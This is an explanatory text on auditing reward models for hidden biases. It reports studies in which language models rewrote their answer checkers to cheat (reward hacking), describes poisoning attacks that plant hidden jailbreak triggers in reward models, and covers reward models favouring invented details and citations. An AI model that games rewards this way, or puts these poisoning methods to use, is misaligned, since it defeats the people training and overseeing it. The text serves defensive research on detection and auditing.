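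The other new finding is that a reward model's scores can correlate with the style of a particular language model. For ten language models, the researchers measured the probability each assigned to a response relative to the median of the other nine, and correlated this measure with the reward over 4,800 responses. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but the largest, between a small Skywork reward model and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was 0.37. Style and quality may be correlated in these responses, so this doesn't prove that the reward model rewards the style itself.

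Fein and colleagues divide these biases according to whether a simple correction works. To correct for length, they average the reward model's internal states over long correct answers, subtract the average over short correct answers, and scale the result to a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length one. They then remove that direction from every internal state $\mathbf{h}$ before the model computes the score:

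$$\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

This raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on the long correct answers from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent. A similar correction brought the penalty for hedging to within four points of zero in all five models. The evidence is mixed for position bias, which the researchers include among the biases that this method can correct. In multiple-choice questions from GSM8K, the correction reduced the variation in accuracy across positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa but had no effect on one Skywork model. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a correction can also make a model rely on another feature instead.

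The linear correction only partly reduced sycophancy. On questions that the reward models could answer unaided, they preferred a user's wrong suggestion between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Removing a direction for agreement from the AllenAI model reduced this from 50 to 36 per cent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. But because the correction treats all agreement alike, it also reduced the model's acceptance of correct suggestions, on questions it had got wrong, from 83 to 37 per cent.

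The researchers also place sensitivity to style in the resistant group, though on weaker evidence. They trained a linear classifier to recognise style from the internal states, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. The second one scored between 0.53 and 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. For length, which they consider correctable, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.77.

Pooling data across prompts can make a correction look more complete than it is. Fein and colleagues tested an earlier method that adjusts scores for length across a whole dataset. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-$n$ compares, the average absolute correlation was about 0.10 before the adjustment and 0.116 after it.

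### Rare features with large effects

An exploit may work on every prompt and still have little influence on an audit if few responses contain it. Take the earlier example of a trick that appears in 0.1 per cent of responses, here those of the reference policy, and adds 3 points, where one point is a standard deviation of the reward. Suppose that the rest of the reward is independent of the exploit. The share of variance that the exploit explains is

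$$0.001 \times 0.999 \times 3^2 \approx 0.009,$$

or 0.9 per cent. An auditor who found this feature at the bottom of a table of explained variance would have little reason to investigate it.

Now suppose a developer draws 1,000 responses to a prompt and keeps the best. The chance that at least one contains the exploit is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

A response with the exploit isn't always selected, because the best ordinary response also scores about 3 points above average. If the rest of the reward is normally distributed, the selected response contains the exploit for about a third of prompts.

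Training can have a similar effect. With $\beta = 0.5$ in the same units, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{3/0.5} = e^6 \approx 403$. Its share rises from 0.1 per cent to

$$\frac{0.001 \times 403}{0.001 \times 403 + 0.999} \approx 0.29.$$

This result depends on the independence assumption. The optimal policy also gives more weight to responses that score well for other reasons, and this weight cancels out of the fraction only if it is the same for responses with and without the exploit. If responses with the exploit score one point lower in other respects, perhaps because they are badly written, the multiplier falls to $e^4 \approx 55$ and the share to about 5 per cent.

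Experiments confirm that training can amplify rare exploits, although not as predictably as the formula suggests. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models arithmetic puzzles and let them rewrite the program that checked their answers. They first trained the models on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2 per cent cheated. The models hardly ever cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but by the end Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in over 96 per cent of its answers. Llama3.1-8B was trained on the same examples, but its cheating rate stayed near zero.

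Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tracked 325 training runs on programming problems and recorded when at least half of a model's responses exploited a loophole. Models that exploited it more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner. The timing also depended on prompt order, learning rate and the number of responses sampled per prompt, and it varied between runs with identical settings. Both studies used automatic tests as the reward instead of a learned reward model, but they show why an auditor shouldn't treat the 29 per cent as a forecast for a particular run.

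The damage that rare reward errors can do depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when this happens too slowly (when errors are "heavy-tailed"), a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the reference policy, even with a penalty on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference. Suppose one response in a million has an error of a million points. Raising its frequency to one in a thousand adds about 1,000 points to the average reward but only about 0.006 to the KL divergence. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured were consistent with light-tailed errors, so the result remains a warning about other sources of reward.

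### Hidden triggers and unusual text

A regression cannot estimate the effect of a feature that never varies in the audit data, and a perturbation test measures only the edits that the auditor makes. A hidden trigger can therefore escape both. If an attacker corrupts part of the preference data, a reward model can learn to score responses normally except when the input contains the trigger, and then to favour harmful responses. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), the researchers had to corrupt at least 5 per cent of the data before the behaviour carried over to the trained policy. *GREAT* (2025) cites earlier attacks that needed between 1 and 5 per cent, and develops triggers that don't rely on one fixed phrase, so a search for a suspicious string could miss them. If the trigger is absent from the audit data, the scores may look like those of a clean model,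 and the rarer the trigger is, the more responses an auditor would need to sample to find it by chance.

Reward models can also give high scores to strange text that nobody planted. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. They tested three reward models with top benchmark results, which scored the worse response higher in 79 to 100 per cent of the pairs that people judged, depending on the model. Some of these responses had obvious defects. Substituting synonyms in existing responses, which is closer to an ordinary perturbation test, succeeded in only 13 to 20 per cent of cases.

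Disagreement between reward models was a useful warning only for unusual responses. In a controlled experiment, its correlation with true quality was $-0.70$ for responses from the adversarial language model and $-0.05$ for ordinary ones. The method also misses any flaw that both reward models share. Using disagreement to find bad responses and then retraining the reward model on them required no extra human labels, but it took 672 GPU hours, three times as many as standard training.

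### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for cancelling effects is to report results by subgroup. In the reassuring sentence example, suppose the sentence's effect on medical prompts has a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1. Ten medical prompts then give a standard error of about 0.3, which is small enough to detect the effect. An auditor who samples prompts at random would need about 100 to get ten medical ones.

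Smaller effects take far more data to detect. Ghazaryan and Dönmez had 78 religion pairs, and their confidence intervals included zero for four of their five main models. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.416 in log-odds would take about 190 pairs. Testing subgroups also means running more tests, which produces more false alarms, and the auditor has to know which subgroups to define.

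In a regression, an interaction term does the same job by letting the effect of one feature depend on another. If $S$ is 1 when a response contains the sentence and $M$ is 1 when the prompt is medical, the auditor fits

$$r = b_0 + b_1 S + b_2 M + b_3 SM + e.$$

Here $b_1$ is $-0.2$ and $b_3$ is $2.2$, because the sentence's effect on medical prompts is $b_1 + b_3 = 2$. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) argues for studying such combinations because length, sentiment and politeness had weak effects individually, but their combined influence could amplify bias.

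Interaction terms need more data than average effects because they compare one effect with another. If half the prompts are medical, it takes four times as many prompts to measure the difference between a feature's effects on medical and other prompts as precisely as its average effect. If only a tenth are medical, it takes about 11 times as many. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features form 190 pairs, so tests at the 5 per cent level would produce nine or ten false alarms on average even if no pair interacted.

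Examining the highest-scoring responses instead of the average helps to find rare exploits. In the earlier example, the exploit occurs in 0.1 per cent of responses and adds 3 standard deviations to the reward. If the auditor scores 100,000 responses and the rest of the reward is normally distributed, about 185 responses will score more than 3 standard deviations above the ordinary average, and about 50 of those will contain the exploit. Reading all 185 would take one person about 15 hours at five minutes each, whereas finding 50 exploits by reading responses at random would mean reading about 50,000. The reader still has to recognise what is wrong with the responses, which is difficult if the exploit is a persuasive error.

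An auditor can score every possible response instead of a sample if the responses are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token response to value-laden prompts, and found that the scores depended strongly on how the prompt framed the question. This approach doesn't extend far beyond one token, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token responses.

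Researchers have also begun to estimate how often language models will do things that never occurred in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the most extreme results on 100 to 1,000 queries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates from 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 queries reliably predicted the worst risks in the other 70 per cent, although the whole set came from paraphrasing 309 originals. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), methods of this general kind typically look for specific features of the output, hold the prompt fixed, or need access to the model's internal states. Extrapolation also assumes that future extreme results will have the same causes as those already observed. If a trigger never appears in the test queries, the highest scores on those queries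 can be the same whether or not the reward model responds to it.

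## Searching for features nobody has listed

Regressions and perturbation tests cover only the features that an auditor measures or edits. This may be a weakness of the auditor's list rather than of the tests, in which case software that adds candidate features automatically could take an audit well beyond length and formatting. Researchers have tried asking language models for candidates, reading features from a model's internal states, and searching directly for responses with the wrong score. All three methods find faults that nobody had listed, but each needs something that an auditor may not have.

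### Language models that propose biases

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search that starts without a list of features. An attribute can be any property of a text that a language model can describe. To test an attribute $A$, a second language model rewrites responses to make pairs that differ, as nearly as possible, only in $A$. The strength of the bias, $R(A)$, is the average difference in score between the two versions, as in other perturbation tests.

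Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges the same pairs. $J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which it picks the version with the attribute, counting a tie as half. The attribute is a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning that it raises the reward but the judge more often picks the version without it.

The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, which helps it find biases that cancel out in an overall average. Across 512 prompts of many kinds, putting an answer into list form changed the score from the reward model Skywork-V2-8B by 0.02 points, well within the margin of error. On 64 requests for how-to guides, the same change raised the score by 2.30 points.

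For each topic, six open language models answer a set of synthetic prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt and suggests attributes that distinguish the high-scoring ones. The researchers reverse the scores before showing them to this model, so the answers the reward model scored highest appear to be the worst. They hoped this would steer it towards undesirable attributes.

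The program then measures $R(A)$ and $J(A)$ for every candidate and keeps those that best combine a high $R(A)$ with a low $J(A)$. A language model writes four variations on each of these, and the cycle repeats until the run has tested about 320 attributes. The final candidates go through a validation round with new prompts, three different rewriting models and a correction for multiple tests. A person then removes duplicates and anything that isn't clearly undesirable.

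Skywork-V2-8B ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. The search produced 17 candidate biases from 7 of the 20 topics. On unseen test data, 10 of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. Some of the biases favoured particular content, which a word count would not have identified as a fault. Answers about the model's own nature scored higher if they claimed that it learns continuously from its interactions. Answers to people seeking help with unethical behaviour scored higher if they described the mistakes that get people caught.

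### Triple spaces and invented details

The most surprising bias favoured answers about politics with three spaces between words. The search that found it began with one sampled response containing a typo, which led to the candidate "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". Typos lowered the reward by 0.40 points, as they should, and a variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spaces, raised the reward by 0.91, although the judge chose the spaced version in only 22 per cent of pairs. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, and the judge chose them in 3 per cent of pairs.

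A single round of suggestions would have stopped at typos. Wang and colleagues compared searches that tested the same number of attributes over different numbers of rounds, and the search with the most rounds seemed to do best. They ran each version only once, so this evidence is weak. A policy also probably wouldn't learn to use triple spaces, since none of the sampled responses contained them. The researchers accept that some of the biases they found may be too far from the reference policy's usual writing to matter in training.

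A more serious finding is that the reward model favoured invented evidence. In one topic, made up of questions about plausible events that never happened, the search found that the reward rose when an answer included a short, uncited quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader problem and wrote a new attribute by hand, asking for specific invented details that were not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the answers containing them in only 16 per cent of pairs. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of that size corresponds to a predicted 93 per cent chance that annotators would choose the invented version.

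The search pointed to this exploit, but a person had to work out what the quotation was an example of. The questions also made the judge's task fairly easy, because once a judge classifies the event as invented, it can reject every detail about it. An invented legal case in an otherwise accurate answer is much harder to detect.

### Where the proposals run out

This method can't report an exploit that fools the judge in half the pairs or more, because $J(A)$ is then at least 0.5 and the attribute doesn't count as a bias, however many points it adds. In the earlier example where annotators chose persuasive errors in 65 of 100 pairs, a judge with the same preferences would give $J(A) = 0.65$. The judge's preferences can also put doubtful entries on the list. One of the ten confirmed biases is advising people who are distressed by a conspiracy theory to see a mental health professional, which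 many auditors would consider good advice.

The sampled responses also limit the search, because the first suggestions can only describe attributes that some of those responses have. A test with deliberately injected biases confirmed this. Later variations can go beyond the samples, as they did with the triple spaces, but they aren't guaranteed to move towards a particular exploit.

To save money, Wang and colleagues usually compared the original response with a single rewrite, which leaves in the side effects that RATE's second rewrite is meant to remove. They told the rewriters not to correct mistakes and used models from three companies, which makes a shared side effect less likely, but they could not rule one out.

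### Testing an explanation in both directions

In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model called the explainer reads two responses to the same prompt that received different rewards, and describes behaviours that might explain the difference. Each description is then tested, and it passes only if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response raises that response's reward and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers that one's.

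The two-way test protects against one kind of side effect. Suppose a behaviour is worth $m$ points and any rewrite, whatever its purpose, changes the score by $c$ points. The changes in reward are then

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = m + c, \qquad \Delta_{\text{remove}} = -m + c.$$

Both have the right sign only if $m > |c|$. If the behaviour is worth 0.1 points and rewriting adds 0.3 points through polish, removing the behaviour raises the score by 0.2, and the explanation fails.

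The explainer learns in two stages. It first imitates explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs of responses. It then writes several explanations for each of up to 4,000 more pairs, and the two-way test sorts the explanations into successes and failures. Direct preference optimisation then makes the explainer more likely to write explanations like the successful ones. He and colleagues tested the trained explainer on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. The table shows how many explanations passed in both directions.

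| Target reward model | Preset attributes | GPT-4o | Best trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Skywork, 1.7B | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 45% |

Free-form explanations did better than ones chosen from a preset list, and training improved them further. This supports the idea that short lists are part of the problem. But more than half of the best explainer's descriptions still failed a lenient test, which counts a rise or fall of any size. If the score moved at random and the two directions were independent, a quarter of the explanations would pass.

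A description can correctly state how the higher-scoring response differs from the other one without naming anything that affected the score. For FsfairX, a language model that saw only the two responses and a description from the best explainer could pick the higher-scoring response 92 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent of the descriptions passed the two-way test.

Passing the test is not conclusive either, because some side effects reverse when the edit is reversed. In one example, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the proposed behaviour is answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response was muddled and at one point implied that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the front raised the reward by 2.7 points, but it also gave the response a clear, correct answer that it had lacked. In the higher-scoring response, the edit mainly moved a correct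 answer from the beginning to the end, and the reward fell by 1.3 points. This drop is a better estimate of the effect of answering directly.

### Why tested explanations favour presentation

A two-way test needs behaviours that a small edit can add or remove, which includes most surface features but usually not correct reasoning. The instructions for adding a behaviour forbid the rewriter from fixing mistakes or adding facts or reasoning, and require it to give up if no small edit will do. These rules prevent accidental improvements, but they also make it hard for "the reasoning is correct" to pass the test. Since the explainer learns from whatever passes, its training probably pushes it towards explanations about presentation.

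In one example, a user asks for the solution of $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is $v = -1$. One response works through numbered steps, makes an error in the first step, concludes that $v = 24$ and scores 4.8. The other gives only the answer $v = 4$, with 95 per cent confidence, and scores 2.4. The explainer's three suggested reasons for the first response's higher score are that it explains its steps, restates the equation and simplifies as it goes. All three pass in both directions.

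The explanations may well be true. Both answers are wrong, so correctness can't explain why one scored higher, and presentation is a reasonable guess. But an auditor who read only the explanations would not learn that the reward model had given a high score to false algebra. To find that out, the auditor would have to solve the equation and score a correct answer alongside the other two.

When He and colleagues use the explainer to look for biases, they keep an explanation only if it passes the test and comes from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with human annotators. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they derived six suspicious behaviours. Most concern style, such as padding, prestigious language and repeating the user's own details. A more substantive one is that the reward rose when answers included precise statements of uncertainty, even ones with no basis. Because this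 filter depends on human labels, persuasive errors are again a problem. If the annotators made the same mistake as the reward model, the two agree and the pair is excluded.

The discovered behaviours had some practical value as training data. The researchers added them to rejected responses and retrained the reward models on these examples. FsfairX's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of reward hacking, rose from 70.2 to 77.8 per cent. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8 per cent, so about 3 points of the gain came from targeting the behaviours. For the small Skywork model, the targeted examples beat ordinary data by only 0.4 points.

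### Reading features from inside a model

A fault that is hard to describe might still affect a model's internal states. Sparse autoencoders, which Song and colleagues used on false steps in mathematics, split those states into features. People can often work out what a feature represents by reading the responses that activate it most strongly.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders more broadly in *IR³*. Their method is for auditors who have a trained policy and the model it started from, but not the reward model. They first reconstruct a reward from the differences between the two models. The optimal-policy formula makes this possible in principle, because responses that training made more common should have higher rewards. If training raises the share of padded answers from 2 to 20 per cent, their odds rise about 12-fold, which implies that padding was worth about $2.5\beta$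 points.

They train a new network to pick out the trained policy's response from a set that also contains four responses from the original model. The network's scores serve as the reconstructed reward. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstruction ranked 84 to 88 per cent of response pairs in the same order as the original reward model.

The final layer of the new network is linear, so the sparse autoencoder splits each reward into a sum of contributions:

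$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c.$$

Here $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ in the response, and $\omega_i$ is the number of points that each unit of activity adds. The auditor then needs a set of responses already known to be exploits. Let $\bar H_i$ be the average contribution of feature $i$ on those responses, and let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the mean and standard deviation of its contribution in the general population of responses. The hacking index is

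$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The method flags a feature if $\bar H_i$ is positive and $H_i$ exceeds 2, meaning that its average contribution on exploits is more than two standard deviations above normal.

Comparing exploits with the general population keeps useful features off the list. Suppose a helpfulness feature adds 1.5 points on exploits and 1.4 on responses in general, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its index is 0.33. A padding feature that adds 0.7 points on exploits and 0.1 on responses in general, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has an index of 3.

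Beigi and colleagues tested the method on an artificial setting with a known true reward, on length bias and on excessive refusals. They used the combined contribution of the flagged features to tell exploiting responses from ordinary ones. In random pairs of one exploiting and one ordinary response, this measure ranked the exploiting one higher 86 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the setting. The figure was 68 to 72 per cent for the proxy reward and 58 to 79 per cent for simple rules written for each setting, which worked best on length bias. Penalising the flagged features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent without reducing refusals of harmful ones.

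### What the labelled exploits determine

For length bias, the features that emerged represented elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padding with lists. For excessive refusals, they represented refusal phrases, hedging and appeals to safety. An auditor could have listed most of these in advance. The researchers gave the method examples of well-known surface exploits and it found the features associated with them, so the familiar results don't necessarily show a limit of sparse autoencoders. The researchers estimate that the method needs 100 to 500 labelled examples and acknowledge that this restricts its use against exploits nobody expected.

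Averaging over a mixed set of examples can hide a feature. If a quarter of the exploits share a trick that raises a feature four standard deviations above normal, and the feature is normal in the rest, its average is only one standard deviation above normal, so the method doesn't flag it. Sorting the examples by type would solve this, but only for an auditor who already understands the types.

The choice of comparison group can also mislead. Suppose a reward model gives one point to any answer that cites a legal case in proper form, whether or not the case exists, and 2 per cent of all responses contain such a citation. The feature's average contribution is then 0.02 points, with a standard deviation of 0.14. On a set of invented citations its contribution is 1 point, which gives an index of 7. A set of genuine citations would give the same index. The method would therefore flag citations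 in general, and penalising the feature would discourage real ones too. An auditor should instead compare invented citations with genuine ones. If no feature differs between them, the fault is probably that the reward model doesn't represent whether a case exists.

Because the reconstruction comes from a policy's behaviour, it can't reveal an exploit that the policy hasn't learned. An auditor with access to the reward model can apply the autoencoder to it directly, as Song and colleagues did, but still needs labels to tell harmful features from useful ones. Wang and colleagues report that their early attempts to find undesirable features that raise reward worked less well with sparse autoencoders than with a language model.

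### Generating the failures directly

An auditor can also skip the features and look for responses with the wrong score. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, let the reward model guide the search. To find bad answers with high scores, they start with a policy trained on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write what annotators rejected. At each step, the method takes the policy's five most likely next tokens and picks the one that maximises

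$$r\big(x, [y_{<i}, v]\big) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $v$ is the candidate token, $y_{<i}$ the text so far, and $\pi^-$ the reversed policy. The first term favours text that scores well and the second favours fluent text. The result is a failure if it scores higher than the response that annotators originally preferred. A similar search, using a policy trained on the real preferences, looks for good answers with low scores.

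The researchers tested this on two datasets about helpful and harmless behaviour. The method clearly beat random edits and rewrites based on preset attributes at finding good answers that score too low. It had no clear advantage at finding exploits, which are bad answers that score too high, and missed many of them. Considering ten or more tokens at each step instead of five uncovered more exploits but made the text less readable.

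A search like this is useful mainly because it can build rare text one token at a time, instead of waiting for a sample to contain it. But it can miss a hidden trigger made of three unusual words if the reward jumps only when all three are present, because adding the first word alone doesn't raise the score. All three words may also fall outside the five most likely tokens.

The method also assumes that a policy trained on reversed preferences writes bad answers. This assumption is reasonable when the preferences concern obvious harm, and Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check it. The assumption fails where annotators preferred persuasive errors. Reversing those preferences would produce a policy that tends to write plain, correct answers, and the search would report the high-scoring ones as failures.

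Even a real failure can have several possible causes. In one case, the user wanted to launch a cyberattack on a bank. The search produced a refusal full of misspellings and erratic capitals, which scored $-1.2$, while an answer suggesting ways to carry out the attack scored 2.1. The reward model may have penalised the capitals, the spelling or the refusal itself. The last explanation is plausible because the answer that annotators had preferred for this prompt also described an attack. Pathmanathan and Huang note that their method finds failures but does not identify their causes.

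### What each search has to be given

| Search | What the auditor must supply | Misses it can repair | Misses that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed biases | A judge that recognises the fault | Unlisted attributes, including ones that matter on only one topic | Errors that convince the judge |
| Trained explanations | Human preferences that reflect the fault | Specific behaviours that preset attributes are too broad to describe | Faults that both responses share or that small edits can't change |
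| Internal features | Labelled exploits | Further cases of a known exploit that is hard to count in the text | Exploits with no examples |
| Guided generation | A policy that reliably writes bad answers | High-scoring text too rare to appear in a sample | Inputs that the search doesn't reach |

Attribution misses some flaws because its list of features is too short. A search can find that a reward model favours triple spaces, or that an empty reassuring sentence raises the score only on medical questions, because a competent judge can see what is wrong once the search produces an example. A longer list doesn't help with errors that the judge, the annotators and the reward model all accept.

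If the judge in Wang and colleagues' method could look up every case in a legal database, it would reject the invented ones, $J(A)$ would fall, and the search could report the exploit. An auditor could also use guided generation to produce unusual high-scoring answers to legal questions and have a language model suggest what they have in common. Someone would still have to check whether the cited cases exist, but only in those answers.

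## Testing an audit with planted exploits

Nobody has a complete list of the exploits in an ordinary reward model, so an auditor can't calculate how many an audit missed. If someone plants exploits in a reward model, the auditor can calculate the share that the audit finds, which is its recall. Running the same audit on reward models without the planted exploits gives its false alarm rate.

### The procedure

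The test needs planters, who build the models, and auditors, who examine them. The planters first list classes of exploit that could do damage in the intended use. For a legal assistant, the list might include padding, flattery, invented citations, phrases that raise the score on only one kind of question, and hidden triggers. Each class needs several different exploits, because an audit that finds a reward for invented court cases might still miss one for invented statutes.

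The easiest way to plant an exploit is to add a bonus to a finished reward model's score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\,z(x,y),$$

where $z(x,y)$ is 1 if the response contains the exploit and 0 otherwise. The planters choose $b$, so they know the exploit's strength exactly. They need a program that can compute $z$, but for invented citations they can write the false cases themselves and search for those names. This method can't test an audit that reads the model's internal states, because the bonus leaves those states unchanged.

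The planters can instead alter the preference data so that responses with the exploit usually win, then train a reward model on it. Real exploits often arise this way, but the planters no longer control the exploit's strength and have to measure it. They can take pairs in which the reward model prefers the better response, add the exploit to the worse one, and count how often the preference reverses. If it almost never reverses, the planting has failed, and an auditor who reports nothing has made no mistake.

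Researchers can plant a citation exploit in a reward model because they control what earns points. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that nobody can plant such an exploit, because any language model asked for a source can already invent one. That objection is sound for tests that plant loopholes in a policy's environment, but planting an exploit in a reward model doesn't require control over what a policy can write.

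Clean control models should go through the same training. If the altered data contain 2,000 responses with invented cases, the controls' data should also contain 2,000, half of them preferred and half rejected. Otherwise an auditor might recognise a planted model merely because it was trained on strange citations.

The auditors receive the models in random order, without knowing which classes the planters used or how many models are clean. Before the audit starts, the planters write down what will count as a detection. If a reward model favours invented legal cases, the finding "it likes legal language" should probably not count. They then report recall and false alarms for each class, because an overall figure can hide large differences between classes. For example, an audit that finds all of 20 padding exploits and none of 20 citation exploits has an overall recall of 50 per cent.

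### A test on medical images

Researchers used most of this design on image classifiers before anyone applied it to reward models. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether methods meant to explain a classifier's decisions reveal that it relies on an irrelevant, or "spurious", signal.

In one task, a classifier estimated a patient's age group from a hand X-ray. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty, so the classifier could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. They also planted a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

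To confirm that a classifier relied on the tag, the researchers took untagged images that it had placed outside the age group paired with the tag. They then added the tag and measured the fraction of images that the classifier switched to that group. A classifier counted as spurious if this score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

These cut-offs give two clearly different groups but leave out everything in between. Suppose an auditor used them for reward models, and the better response in each pair leads by one point on average, with small leads more common than large ones (an exponential distribution). Adding an exploit worth $b$ points to the worse response then reverses a fraction $1-e^{-b}$ of the preferences, so scores of 0.1 and 0.85 correspond to exploits worth about 0.1 and 1.9 points. An exploit worth 0.5 points would belong to neither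 group, yet with $\beta = 0.1$ optimal training would multiply its odds by nearly 150. Anyone planting exploits should therefore include moderate strengths and report recall at each strength.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations in three ways:

- **Known signal.** For an image with the tag, they measured how closely a spurious model's explanation matched the correct one, which points only to the tag.
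- **Unknown signal.** For an image without the tag, they measured how similar the explanations of spurious and normal models were. If the two look alike, a person who doesn't know about the tag gets no warning.
- **False alarm.** For an image with the tag, they compared a normal model's explanation with a spurious model's. If these look alike, the method raises suspicion about a model that ignores the tag.

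Four of the methods produce heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the decision. Their known-signal scores for the tag on hand X-rays were 0.65 to 0.81, on a similarity scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The heatmaps found the tag when it was there, but their false-alarm scores were 0.51 to 0.68, so they also tended to highlight it for models that didn't use it. All four did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

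The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge a dog-breed classifier. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group heard in advance about possible spurious signals and the other did not. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
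|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prediction only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Of the explanations tested, only TCAV led people to reject the spurious model, and only when they had been given a warning. TCAV measures how much a classifier depends on a concept that someone has named beforehand, so, like a regression diagnostic, it can't reveal a signal that nobody has thought of.

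Among people who had no warning, those who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 and the normal one a 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The explanations seem to have raised mild doubt, which would hardly have kept the faulty classifier out of use.

### Information that people cannot see

The evidence from the unknown-signal measure is weaker than the evidence from the people. For three of the four heatmap methods, the scores on hand X-rays were between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the study's scale, so the explanations of spurious and normal models did differ. But it is hard to tell whether the tag caused the difference without knowing how much the explanations of two normal models differ.

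Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, showed that the unknown-signal measure can fail to distinguish informative heatmaps from noise. They constructed ideal heatmaps, which reveal a spurious model as clearly as a heatmap can, and heatmaps of pure noise. The measure gave 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise.

They proposed a different test. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They then trained a second classifier on explanations from 70 of each to predict whether an explanation came from a spurious model. The divergence score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, and guessing gives 0.5.

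On dSprites, a dataset of simple flat shapes, heatmaps scored 0.72 to 0.83, depending on the signal. On 3dshapes, which shows coloured solids in a room, they scored 0.99 to 1.00. They still scored at least 0.98 there on images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class paired with it, and a person looking at those heatmaps would see nothing wrong.

Cardozo and colleagues correctly conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about unknown spurious signals, but the signal in their test was unknown only in a limited sense. The classifier had learned from 140 labelled models, including 70 spurious ones that all had the same signal as the models in the test. An auditor with one unfamiliar reward model has no such collection. A stricter test would train the classifier on models with a stripe or a square and test it on models with added noise.

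The two studies are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues found that people couldn't use the explanations to detect an unknown signal, while Cardozo and colleagues found that a trained program could extract one it had already encountered. A planted-exploit test for a reward model should therefore cover the whole audit, including the person who reads the output, because an auditor may not notice a trace of an exploit even when the residuals of a regression contain one.

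### Biases injected into a reward model

Wang and colleagues, whose automated search uses a language model to propose biases, ran the most direct test on a learned reward model. They chose three attributes that a program can recognise: opening with a word such as "Sure" or "Certainly", using section headings, and using lists. For each, they added $b$ points to the reward model's score whenever a response had the attribute. They replaced the judge with a second copy of the reward model and subtracted $b$ points from its score for the same attribute. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that might affect a reward model's score.

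The search often proposed the "Sure" attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Wang and colleagues point out that the language model evidently does more than compare high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones. It may also suggest attributes because they are noticeable, which would help it find familiar habits like "Sure" but not an exploit that looks like ordinary text.

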